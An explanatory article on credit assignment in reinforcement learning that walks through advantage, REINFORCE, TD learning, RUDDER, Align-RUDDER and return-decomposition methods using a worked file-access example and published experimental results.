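# Hindsight credit assignment, return decomposition and counterfactual contribution methods in reinforcement learning

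## What does it mean to credit an action, and how does a useful acquisition differ from a habit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

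Rewards often come long after the actions that brought them about. A chess program, for example, gets its only reward after the last move, though the move that won the game may have come much earlier. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which earlier actions brought about a reward. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as the problem of estimating, from a limited amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome.

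Three families of methods try to credit an action by that influence. Return decomposition trains a model to predict an episode's total reward and splits the prediction into a contribution for each step. Hindsight credit assignment measures how much more likely an earlier action is once the outcome is known. Counterfactual contribution methods estimate whether the agent would have reached the same reward if it had acted differently. All three build on a few older concepts.

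### States, returns and advantage

An episode is one complete run of a task. At each step the agent is in some state (a description of its situation), picks an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing those probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onward. Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

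The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from s if it keeps to its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better, on average, than the agent's usual choice in that state.

A small invented case, the access example, illustrates this with numbers. An agent has to change a file in a shared code repository. It first requests write access with probability 0.5. It then writes a progress note with probability 0.5, whether or not it requested access, and the episode ends. The agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if it has write access and 0.4 if it does not, since a colleague might make the change for it. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The note does not affect the probability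 of success.

The value at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Requesting access raises it to 0.8 and not requesting access lowers it to 0.4, so the two actions have advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. Writing the note doesn't change the value in either case, so writing it and leaving it out both have an advantage of 0.

The access request is a useful acquisition, an action by which the agent gains a resource, a permission or a piece of information that raises its chance of the rewarded outcome. Its advantage is positive. The note is an incidental habit, an action the agent takes often but that does not change this chance, so its advantage is zero. How often an action appears in successful episodes is a poor guide to which kind it is. If the agent wrote its note in 95 episodes out of 100 and otherwise behaved as before, the note would appear in 95% of successful episodes and the access request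 in two thirds, but the note would be just as common in the failures.

In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) justify measuring an action against the agent's usual behaviour, instead of simply using Q, by reading the advantage as a causal effect. In the statistics of experiments, the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and the outcome of some alternative treatment. An agent usually has many alternatives, so Pan and colleagues choose what would normally have happened, which for an agent means following its own policy. They illustrate the benefit with a toy environment in which the agent moves up for a reward of 1 or down for 0 at every step, and neither move affects anything later. Q for moving up still includes all the later rewards, so it changes whenever the agent's later behaviour changes. The advantage of moving up is just 1 minus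 the probability of moving up in that state. When they tracked an agent learning a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the advantages also changed less than the Q-values from one policy update to the next. The causal reading requires that the agent observe the environment in full, so that no hidden factor can drive both the action and the outcome.

An action's advantage depends on both the action and the policy. If the agent in the access example requests access with probability p, the advantage of requesting is 0.4 × (1 − p). This is 0.2 when p is one half and close to zero when the agent almost always asks, even though the permission still doubles its chance of success. The advantage also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a key, which is worth collecting only if the agent then goes on to use it on the door. Similarly, an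 agent that obtained write access but never used it would gain nothing, and its requests would be a habit like the note.

### What REINFORCE gives each action

The credit of an action is the number by which a learning rule raises or lowers the probability of an action that the agent took in an episode. Policy-gradient methods use such a number directly: they shift the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that increases the expected return. The simplest of them is Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, whose name, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, abbreviates "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In modern notation, without discounting, the update after one episode is

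θ ← θ + η · Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The nonnegative factor η is the step size. The characteristic eligibility, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction in which changing θ makes the chosen action more probable. The credit is the offset reinforcement, which is the return minus a baseline b. The action becomes more probable if the credit is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The baseline may be any number that does not depend on the action. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) contains the short proof. Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, the baseline's share of the update is b(s) times the sum of the gradients of all the action probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the baseline drops out. What it changes is the noise. The usual choice is the value of the state,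 which an algorithm can learn as it goes: in the version that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, each observed return serves twice, once to correct the estimate of V and once, minus that estimate, as the credit. A return minus the value averages out to exactly the advantage. (The two terms blur in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the word "advantage" to the single-episode difference itself, which is strictly a noisy sample of it.)

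If the baseline for both decisions in the access example is the starting value, 0.6, every action the agent took gets a credit of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 after a success and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 after a failure. REINFORCE therefore gives the request and the note the same credit within an episode. Their credits differ only when averaged over episodes, because requests occur with successes more often than notes do.

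| Action taken | Chance of success | Credit after a success | Credit after a failure | Average credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests access | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Does not request access | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Writes the note | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not write the note | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

For the request the sum is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2, and for the note it is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the rule gives both actions the correct credit on average. But the note's credit is never 0 in a single episode. The agent learns that the note is worthless only because undeserved gains and losses cancel over many episodes. After 25 episodes that contain a note, its average credit still has a standard error of about 0.1, which is half the advantage of the request that the agent needs to detect.

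A good baseline reduces the noise in credit but cannot remove all of it. With no baseline, every action would get 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Writing the note and leaving it out would both average 0.6, so the equal pushes would still cancel, but the average squared credit, which sets the noise in the note's updates, would be 0.6. A baseline of 0.6 lowers it to 0.24, and a baseline that takes account of access, 0.8 with it and 0.4 without, lowers it to 0.20. The remaining noise comes from luck in the final outcome, which neither decision controls. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that REINFORCE is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average, but that they vary so much from sample to sample that learning can be slow and may need a great many episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies this as the central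 difficulty of policy gradients, since the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate precisely.

### One reward after 200 steps

The problem is worse in longer episodes. In a 200-step episode with the access request at the first step and the only reward at the end, the return from any step, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, equals that final reward. If the baseline is one number for the whole episode, all 200 actions therefore receive the same credit. A baseline that varies with the state makes the credits differ, but only to the extent that we have already learned which states are promising, and learning that is much of the purpose of credit assignment.

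Updating the other 199 steps does harm even if none of them matters. Each step gets a push of +0.4 or −0.6. For an irrelevant step these pushes average to zero, but each one still changes the action's probability, so the probability drifts. Nothing in the rule draws it back, because the expected reward is the same whatever the probability of an irrelevant action. A short run of lucky successes can therefore strengthen a habit that has no effect on the reward, and the habit may then persist.

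Language-model agents are in this position. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites one set-up in which agents working on software tasks took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that such a model reads and writes) per episode. The common training method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same prompt several times and uses the average return as the baseline. Every token in an attempt then gets the same credit, whether it was part of choosing the right programming interface or of formatting the output. A wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same credit as each of the dozens of correct actions that follow it. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn episode than in a single-turn one. That figure comes from a scaling argument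 about variance, not a measurement. In standard deviations the factor would be ten, which is still a serious handicap.

### Time as a stand-in for cause

The other classical route does not wait for the end of the episode. In temporal-difference (TD) learning the agent keeps a running estimate of V. After each step it compares the estimate for the state that it left with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state that it reached. The gap is the TD error,

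δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the agent corrects V(sₜ) by a fraction of it. The TD error also serves as an estimate of the advantage of the action just taken. In the access example, with correct values and no discounting, it does this perfectly. The request moves the agent from a state worth 0.6 to one worth 0.8, so its TD error is +0.2 in every episode, whether the episode later succeeds or fails. The note moves the agent between two states of equal value and gets 0.

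Correct values are hard to learn. The simplest version, TD(0), passes information about a reward back only one step at a time, as Pan and colleagues point out. If the estimates start at zero and the agent walks through the same 200 states in every episode, it needs at least 200 episodes before the final reward affects the first state. To speed this up, TD(λ) keeps a trace of recently visited states and applies each TD error to all of them, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is another number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a TD error at the last step reaches the state ten steps earlier with a weight of 0.54, and the state in which the agent requested access, 199 steps earlier, with a weight of about five millionths.

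So the size of the correction depends on how long ago something happened. Discounting works in the same direction: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of the episode counts for 0.14 at the beginning. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a game in which an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. An agent that is still exploring picks up the key, wanders for hundreds of pointless steps, and then goes through the door. Until the value estimates become accurate, methods that assign credit by recency give those steps more credit than picking up the key, even though the key is a useful acquisition and the wandering is incidental. Pignatelli and colleagues allow that recency might be a fair guide when the policy is already optimal, but in early exploration the influential action tends to be far from the reward.

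Recency nonetheless has theoretical support. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, trace the heuristic to Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis. They prove that learning rules that weight later TD errors by their delay converge to the correct values if the weights never increase with delay. They also give an example in which a rule that breaks this condition diverges. The example has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The agent moves from either state to the other with probability 0.6, and it updates each state with the TD error observed one step later instead of the immediate one. That error comes from the other state more often than not, so the estimates diverge whenever they start out unequal.

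That is a warning against replacing one fixed timetable with another, such as giving the most credit to actions a set number of steps back. A rule that considers what the action and the outcome were might still do better, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) starts from this possibility. The paper lists the reliance on time among four difficulties of the standard methods. It describes time as a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but a heuristic that learning can improve on.

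### Agreement on average

In the access example, REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.6 gives the request a credit of +0.4 or −0.6, depending on how the episode ends, while the TD error computed from correct values gives it +0.2 every time. Both average +0.2. In general, unbiased credit rules estimate the same advantage, so given enough episodes they agree on whether an action was a useful acquisition or an incidental habit. They differ in how noisy they are, what they must learn before they work, and how they fail.

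REINFORCE needs to learn little beyond the average return, and its credit is correct on average but noisy. The TD rule is more precise, but it needs a value function that distinguishes a state with access from a state without. If the agent's description of its state omits the permission, the two states look the same, so the estimate stays at 0.6 after the request and the request receives a credit of 0, the same as the note. More episodes would reduce the error in REINFORCE's averages but not this error, because a value function without the permission in its input settles on 0.6 however much data the agent collects.

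## How does RUDDER move a delayed reward back to the steps that earned it?

A model that reads the whole episode step by step can retain information about the access request even if the state omits the permission, whereas a value function that takes only the current state as input cannot. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", trains such a model to predict an episode's return. It then gives each step a new reward equal to the amount by which that step changed the prediction.

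"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" explains the idea with a watch repairer deciding whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. He knows the sale price, but the repair and delivery costs vary, and the delivery cost comes later. If he waits for each delivery bill, weather and traffic add noise to his estimate that has nothing to do with the decision to repair. If he already knows the brand's average delivery cost, he can add it to the repair cost immediately, and then he only has to average over his repairs. RUDDER tries to put every agent in this position, where the rewards still to come average zero.

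Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove how much a delay hinders the standard methods. In TD learning, if all estimates start at zero, the first correction to reach a step i steps before the final reward is only that reward times αⁱ⁺¹, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.3 and a delay of ten steps, that is about two millionths of the reward. In methods that average complete returns, such as REINFORCE, random variation in a late reward disturbs the estimates for all the earlier states that can lead to it. The number of those states grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once they include most states.

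### Moving reward without changing the goal

Changing an agent's rewards may lead it to learn a different behavior. If a designer gave a bonus of 0.3 for every progress note in the access example, writing notes would become part of the best policy. RUDDER avoids this by only moving reward between the steps of an episode, so the episode's total reward stays the same.

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. A reward redistribution replaces the original rewards with new ones that have the same sum over the episode, so it always produces a return-equivalent process. The two processes have the same optimal policies (Theorem 1 of the RUDDER paper), because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return and redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return.

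The theorem does not restrict where the reward goes. Giving the note the whole reward after every success would also satisfy it, as would leaving all of it at the end. Some redistributions make learning much easier than others, and the next two theorems describe the best one.

### The ideal redistribution

Take a task without discounting, in which the only reward comes at the end. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is then the return that the agent can expect once it has taken its action at step t. Theorem 2 says that the ideal reward for a step is the change in this quantity since the step before:

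r′ₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

"Ideal" means that after any action, the rewards still to come sum to zero on average. Each reward is a difference between consecutive Q-values, so the middle terms cancel and the rewards after step t add up to the Q-value of the last step minus the Q-value of step t. This averages zero because the Q-value of step t is the average of the last step's Q-value over all the ways the episode may continue. Conversely, if the future rewards sum to zero on average after every action, the steps so far must already have received the whole expected return, and the reward of each step must be the difference between consecutive Q-values.

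The new reward depends on two consecutive steps, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process (the standard model of reinforcement learning, where what follows depends only on the current state and action) it may depend only on the current step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, no reward that depends only on the current step can make the expected future reward zero. They therefore use sequence-Markov decision processes, in which the rewards need not follow the Markov rule but the states still do.

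By Theorem 3, an action's Q-value in the new process equals its expected immediate reward, because the expected sum of future rewards is zero. The learner can therefore estimate Q-values by averaging immediate rewards instead of estimating long-term consequences. These Q-values equal the original ones minus an offset that depends only on the state, so the advantages are unchanged.

The offset is necessary because r′ₜ contains luck as well as the effect of the action. This reward is the sum of the advantage of the action at step t and any surprise in how the environment responded to the previous action. Suppose, in the access example, that the maintainer instead grants only half of all requests. A request is then worth 0.6 (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4). If the maintainer grants it, the expected return rises to 0.8, and the next step receives +0.2 whether or not the agent writes its note.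 From the raw rewards, the note appears to have earned something, and only comparing writing it with leaving it out in the same state shows that it earned nothing.

### Building the rewards from predictions

Nobody knows the true Q-values in advance, so RUDDER estimates them by supervised learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues store completed episodes and train a model to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, with a prediction after every step. The new reward for a step is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Because the predictions are never perfect and the outcome is partly chance, RUDDER adds a correction at the end of the episode, equal to the actual return minus the sum of the new rewards. This keeps the total equal to the original return, as Theorem 1 requires.

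In the access example, a well-trained model predicts 0.6 before the agent acts, 0.8 after the access request and still 0.8 after the note. If the episode then succeeds, the return is 1. The request earns 0.2 above the starting expectation, the note earns 0, and the correction is the remaining 0.2. The correction is due to luck, because the agent fails one time in five even with write access.

| Episode | Starting expectation | Access step | Note step | Correction | Return |
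|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests access, succeeds | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Requests access, fails | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Does not request, succeeds | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Does not request, fails | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

(In the formal version the prediction before the first step counts as zero, so the first step also receives the starting 0.6. It gets that amount whatever the agent does, and a baseline removes it.)

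REINFORCE gave the note +0.4 or −0.6 depending on how the episode ended. RUDDER gives the note 0 every time and the request +0.2 even when the episode fails. The random variation in the outcome is all in the correction, which averages zero with or without access.

The correction also includes the model's prediction errors. A model that did not take write access into account would predict 0.6 throughout, and the correction after a success would be +0.4. From a single episode, we could not tell whether this came from good luck or from a flaw in the model. Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede that the method cannot separate the two early in training. In some experiments they spread the correction evenly over all steps instead of leaving it at the end. In the access example, this would give the note +0.1 after a success with access and −0.4 after a failure, so some of the noise that RUDDER had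 removed would come back.

### What the learner has to leave out

The new rewards improve precision only if the learner credits each action with the reward of its own step and ignores later rewards. If it credited the request with the sum of all rewards from that step to the end, the sum would still be 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so precision would not improve. Ignoring later rewards is harmless if they average zero, which only the ideal redistribution guarantees.

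Suppose the model reacts one step late, so its predictions after a request are 0.6, 0.6, 0.8. The access step then earns nothing and the step after it earns 0.2. The sum is still correct and Theorem 1 still holds, but a learner that uses only each step's own reward gives the useful access step no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that a non-optimal redistribution "*does work*" because the optimal policies stay the same. That is true for a learner that also takes later rewards into account, but a learner that ignores them can assign credit wrongly when the redistribution is imperfect.

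RUDDER corrects for this by using TD learning to estimate the expected future reward that remains after each step, then moving that reward back to the step. In the late-reacting example, 0.2 remains after the request, so the correction adds 0.2 to the access step and subtracts 0.2 from the next one, which restores the right answer. The TD learning also brings back some of the learning problem that the redistribution was meant to remove, though a smaller one if the model is nearly right.

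### Why an LSTM, and what explaining away means

The predictor in RUDDER is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps information in memory cells. Gates control when it writes to them. By default, the network stores nothing, so its prediction stays the same and the step receives no reward. During training, it learns to store something only if there is strong evidence that an event changes the expected return.

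An ordinary feedforward network lacks this default because it makes a fresh prediction from each state. If it predicts 0.62 at one step and 0.57 at the next although nothing relevant happened, the second step gets a reward of −0.05. An LSTM makes errors too, but its consecutive predictions come from nearly the same memory contents, so their errors tend to be similar and to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. Learning the largest changes in Q reduces the prediction error most, so the network learns those first. Arjona-Medina and colleagues find that learning speeds up a great deal even while the redistribution is still far from ideal.

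Another way to split up a prediction is to measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, but this can miss an important action if small changes to it barely affect the output. Methods such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation measure contributions instead, but they use information from later in the sequence, which adds variance to the rewards. RUDDER therefore uses the difference between consecutive predictions in preference to these methods.

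A predictor can also be accurate and still credit the wrong step. In a Markov decision process with a single reward at the end, the last state must contain all the information the reward depends on. In the access example, it would include a field for whether the agent has write access. A model that only had to be right at the end of the episode could read this field and ignore everything else. Its prediction would jump at the last step, so that step would get all the credit and the request would get none. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, because the later state explains the reward so well that the model ignores the earlier cause.

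RUDDER gives the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of full states. Write access then appears in the input only once, at the step where the agent gains it, so the network has to detect it there and store it to predict the outcome. Requiring a prediction at every step also helps, because a network that delays its response makes larger errors in the meantime.

The argument holds only if the differences are statistically independent of each other, so that no later difference reveals an earlier one. Real tasks often violate this condition. An agent with write access will probably commit its change to the repository itself, and the commit is a new difference that reveals the permission again. In RUDDER's video game experiments, the network received the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames together with the current frame, so its input still included part of the state.

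### Three small tasks from 2018

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of one rival approach. In every comparison, they ran 100 trials for each delay and measured how many episodes a method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return, or an equivalent threshold.

In Grid World, the agent moves on a board of 31 by 31 squares. If it visits a bomb to defuse it, it receives a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode with probability one half. Each move towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each move away a small reward, so the agent has to learn that the late, uncertain reward is worth more than the small immediate ones. The episode lasts one and a half times as long as the walk to the bomb. At every delay, RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo learning,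 which averages complete returns, Q(λ), which uses decaying traces like TD(λ), and Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. According to the paper's appendix, RUDDER used the optimal redistribution in this task, so the result may be better evidence for the value of ideal rewards than for an LSTM's ability to find them.

The Choice resembles the access example stretched over a long episode. The agent's first action determines whether it gets a bonus at the end. After that it drifts at random through states that add to or subtract from the final reward, and these additions average zero. The longer the episode, the more noise covers the effect of the one action that matters. The average number of episodes that each method needed was:

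| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 steps | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 steps | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time barely depends on the delay, as the theory predicts. Between delays of 10 and 35 steps, Q(λ) needed 49,000 to 78,000 more episodes for every five additional steps. That growth is faster than linear but much slower than exponential, so the paper's own figures don't support its description of RUDDER's advantage over Q(λ) as exponential in the delay. At 35 steps, RUDDER is about 13 times as fast as Monte Carlo learning and about 100 times as fast as Q(λ).

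The Trace-Back task compares RUDDER with reward shaping, an older technique that adds rewards for moving towards promising states to the original reward. The best policy moves up and then right, which gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other choice gives 50 immediately and nothing later. After the second move, the agent's actions have no effect. At a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 to 1,160 episodes, depending on the variant, while the best form of shaping needed about 35,900 and Q(λ) about 187,000.

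The extra rewards used for shaping were derived from RUDDER's own redistribution, so both methods had much the same information about which steps mattered. But RUDDER removed the reward from the end and shaping did not, so the shaped agents still had to carry the delayed reward back step by step. The comparison omits Monte Carlo learning, which, according to the paper, would solve the task very quickly because the task contains little of the noise that hampers that method.

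### Fifty-two Atari games

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on 52 Atari games. Each agent ran for 200 million frames, and the scores are averages over three random seeds. PPO with and without RUDDER used the settings tuned for PPO alone. The LSTM processed 500 frames at a time, so the redistribution could move a reward back by at most 500 frames.

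PPO with RUDDER learned faster than plain PPO on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would win at least 32 of the 52 about 6% of the time and at least 29 about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for an improvement across all the games is weak.

The stronger claim in "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" is that the method scores considerably higher than PPO in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, four games in which a high score depends on learning a delayed reward. Bowling shows the mechanism most clearly. The original game gives reward only at the end of an episode, and RUDDER moved that reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. The four games suit the method's purpose, but the paper selected them, and four games with three seeds each are too few to estimate how often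 RUDDER would help on a new task with delayed rewards.

The RUDDER paper also lists limits of the method. RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, because training the LSTM takes additional time. LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, where credit assignment is hardest. The redistribution may also introduce spurious rewards, which go to steps that did not contribute to the return. The paper proves that the LSTM's and the agent's learning processes converge together under standard assumptions, but it cannot guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal.

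Later work kept the idea of splitting the return but often dropped the LSTM. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors, including methods that fit a reward to every step so that the sum matches the return, and one that spreads the return evenly over all steps.

### Align-RUDDER: learning from a few good examples

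RUDDER can learn only from successful episodes, and in a hard task an exploring agent may almost never produce one. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) starts from a handful of demonstrations. That is too few to train RUDDER's LSTM, so it uses sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins. Related proteins have the same essential parts in the same order, with other material in between, and biologists find those parts by lining the sequences up. *Align-RUDDER* lines up successful episodes to find the parts they share.

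Align-RUDDER first turns each demonstration into a sequence of events, where an event is a type of change in the state, such as gaining an item. It then lines up the sequences so that matching events fall into the same column. A match between rare events scores more than a match between common ones. The alignment gives a profile of the shared strategy. As the agent acts, the method scores its episode so far against the profile and rewards each step with the change in that score. A correction at the end keeps the total reward equal to the original return.

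The first test was a simple environment in which the agent has to pick up a key and then open a chest. Patil and colleagues knew which steps mattered, so they could count how often each method gave such a step more than the average reward in its episode. With 2, 5 or 10 training episodes, the average rate was 0.96 for alignment and 0.46 for the LSTM. Checking against known answers is more informative about credit than game scores are. However, the environment is tiny, and the comparison covers only small numbers of training episodes, where an LSTM is weakest.

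In two larger grid worlds, with four and eight rooms, Align-RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than the original RUDDER and three methods for learning from demonstrations when there were ten or fewer demonstrations.

The most ambitious test was in the video game Minecraft, where the agent received a reward only for mining a diamond. This requires a long chain of gathering materials and making tools. Patil and colleagues aligned the ten shortest successful human demonstrations, using 19 types of event, nearly all of them changes in the player's inventory. The alignment yielded 31 sub-tasks, and they trained a separate agent for each, first to imitate the demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning.

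The complete system mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, which corresponds to about 80% success on each of the 31 sub-tasks. With 50% success on each, the chance of completing all 31 would be about one in two billion. As far as Patil and colleagues knew, no other system had mined a diamond by learning alone, with sub-goals it had found itself.

Align-RUDDER credits changes in the state and ignores which action the agent took. In Minecraft, it therefore rewards almost only acquisitions, and habits that don't change the inventory get no credit. The choice of events matters more in other settings. If every demonstrator in the access example wrote a progress note and the events included new notes, the note would align as well as the permission and would also get credit. Patil and colleagues accept that the method may select events that are not essential to the goal, but they point out that the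 optimal policy would stay the same and only the gain in speed might disappear.

The method also requires that the demonstrations follow a common strategy. If they don't, there is nothing to align, and the correction returns the whole reward to the end of the episode, which restores the original delay. With many more than about 20 event types, good alignments also become hard to tell from chance ones. Merging event types can help, unless it puts important events into the same group.

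## When does a return predictor credit a step that merely accompanies success?

Many of RUDDER's successors replace its running prediction of the return with a model that outputs a reward for every step, requiring only that an episode's rewards add up to its return. This is simpler and easier to scale, but the model may credit a step that contributes nothing to the outcome, because a step that regularly occurs alongside a useful one can still improve the fit.

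### Rewards that have to add up

The standard objective is least squares, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, take from earlier work by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues. The model r̂ takes a state and an action and outputs a reward. Training adjusts it to minimize the average, over stored episodes, of

(R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

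where R is the episode's return. The agent then learns from r̂ instead of the original reward, using any standard algorithm.

The objective assumes that the return is at least roughly a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and colleagues give the distance a robot runs and the number of products made in a given time as examples. The assumption fits less well when success needs several things at once. For example, if an agent succeeds only when it has two permissions, and it obtains each independently half the time, the best additive fit credits each permission with 0.5, and its prediction is off by 0.25 in every episode.

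r̂ depends only on the current step, so it generally does not achieve RUDDER's ideal redistribution. The agent still has to learn long-term values, though usually from rewards that arrive much sooner.

A more serious problem is that the data constrain the model very little. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the model has to infer 1,000 rewards from a single return. Ren and colleagues call the task "ill-posed" because some reward functions may fit the returns and still be of little use to the agent.

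### A note that follows access

In a variant of the access example, the agent still requests access in half of its episodes, but it now writes the progress note with probability 0.9 if it has access and 0.1 if it does not. The note still has no effect on success.

| Episode contains | Share of episodes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Access and a note | 45% | 0.8 |
| Access, no note | 5% | 0.8 |
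| A note, no access | 5% | 0.4 |
| Neither | 45% | 0.4 |

Episodes with a note succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and episodes without one with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. If the predictor's input contains the note but not the request, perhaps because the log omits permissions, it credits the note with the difference, 0.32. Both probabilities are correct predictions given only whether there is a note, but the credit is wrong, because forcing the agent to write a note in every episode would leave its success rate at 60%.

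Adding the request to the input fixes this. Least squares then gives the request 0.4 and the note 0, because the note adds no information once the request is included. This result depends entirely on the 10% of episodes in which only one of the two occurs. After 1,000 episodes, the estimate of the note's effect has a standard error of about 0.05. If only one of the two occurred in 1% of episodes instead of 10%, the standard error would be about 0.14.

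If the request and the note always occur together, the data contain only episodes with both, which succeed with probability 0.8, and episodes with neither, which succeed with probability 0.4. Any two credits that add up to 0.4 fit these data equally well, however many such episodes there are. The request could get 0.4 and the note 0, or the reverse, or the request 1 and the note −0.6. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and a penalty on the squared weights leads to 0.2 for each, since 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 is less than 0.4² = 0.16.

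Including the permission in the state helps only in part. The model could then compare writing the note with leaving it out when the agent has access. But if the agent never leaves the note out, the network has no examples of that choice and can only extrapolate its reward.

### Spreading the return evenly

Without information about which steps mattered, a method can treat them all alike. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) does this with iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), which gives each state-action pair the average return of the past episodes that contain it and needs no reward model. In tasks with continuous states, where the same pair hardly ever recurs, each step gets the rescaled return of its own episode, and the agent's value network does the averaging. Gangwani and colleagues call this credit "non-committal" and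 consider it a natural choice when the important steps are unknown.

In the variant with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, whether IRCR credits the note depends on whether the state includes the permission. If it doesn't, IRCR assigns 0.76 to writing the note and 0.44 to leaving it out, the same false difference of 0.32. If it does, both choices get 0.8 with access and 0.4 without, so the note gets no credit.

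Gangwani and colleagues tested IRCR on walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, withholding all reward until the last step. Over five random seeds, the learning algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) with IRCR learned faster than the rival methods on every task, while plain SAC learned nothing useful. Spreading credit evenly suits these tasks because the reward mostly measures forward movement and a good run consists largely of good steps. An episode whose outcome depends on one access request is a harder case. Gangwani and colleagues leave the question of whether IRCR converges to future work.

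Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, lies between IRCR and the least-squares fit. At each update it draws K random steps from an episode of T steps, adds up their predicted rewards, multiplies the sum by T/K and fits the result to the return. The purpose is to save computation, since the model no longer has to process the whole episode for every update. But the sampling also changes the objective. Ren and colleagues prove that the new loss equals the least-squares loss plus a penalty on the variance of the rewards within an episode, with weight

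T² · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, the best solution is IRCR's average return divided by T. With K = T, the penalty disappears. Ren and colleagues used K = 64 for 1,000-step tasks, where the penalty is about 1.5% as strong as at K = 1.

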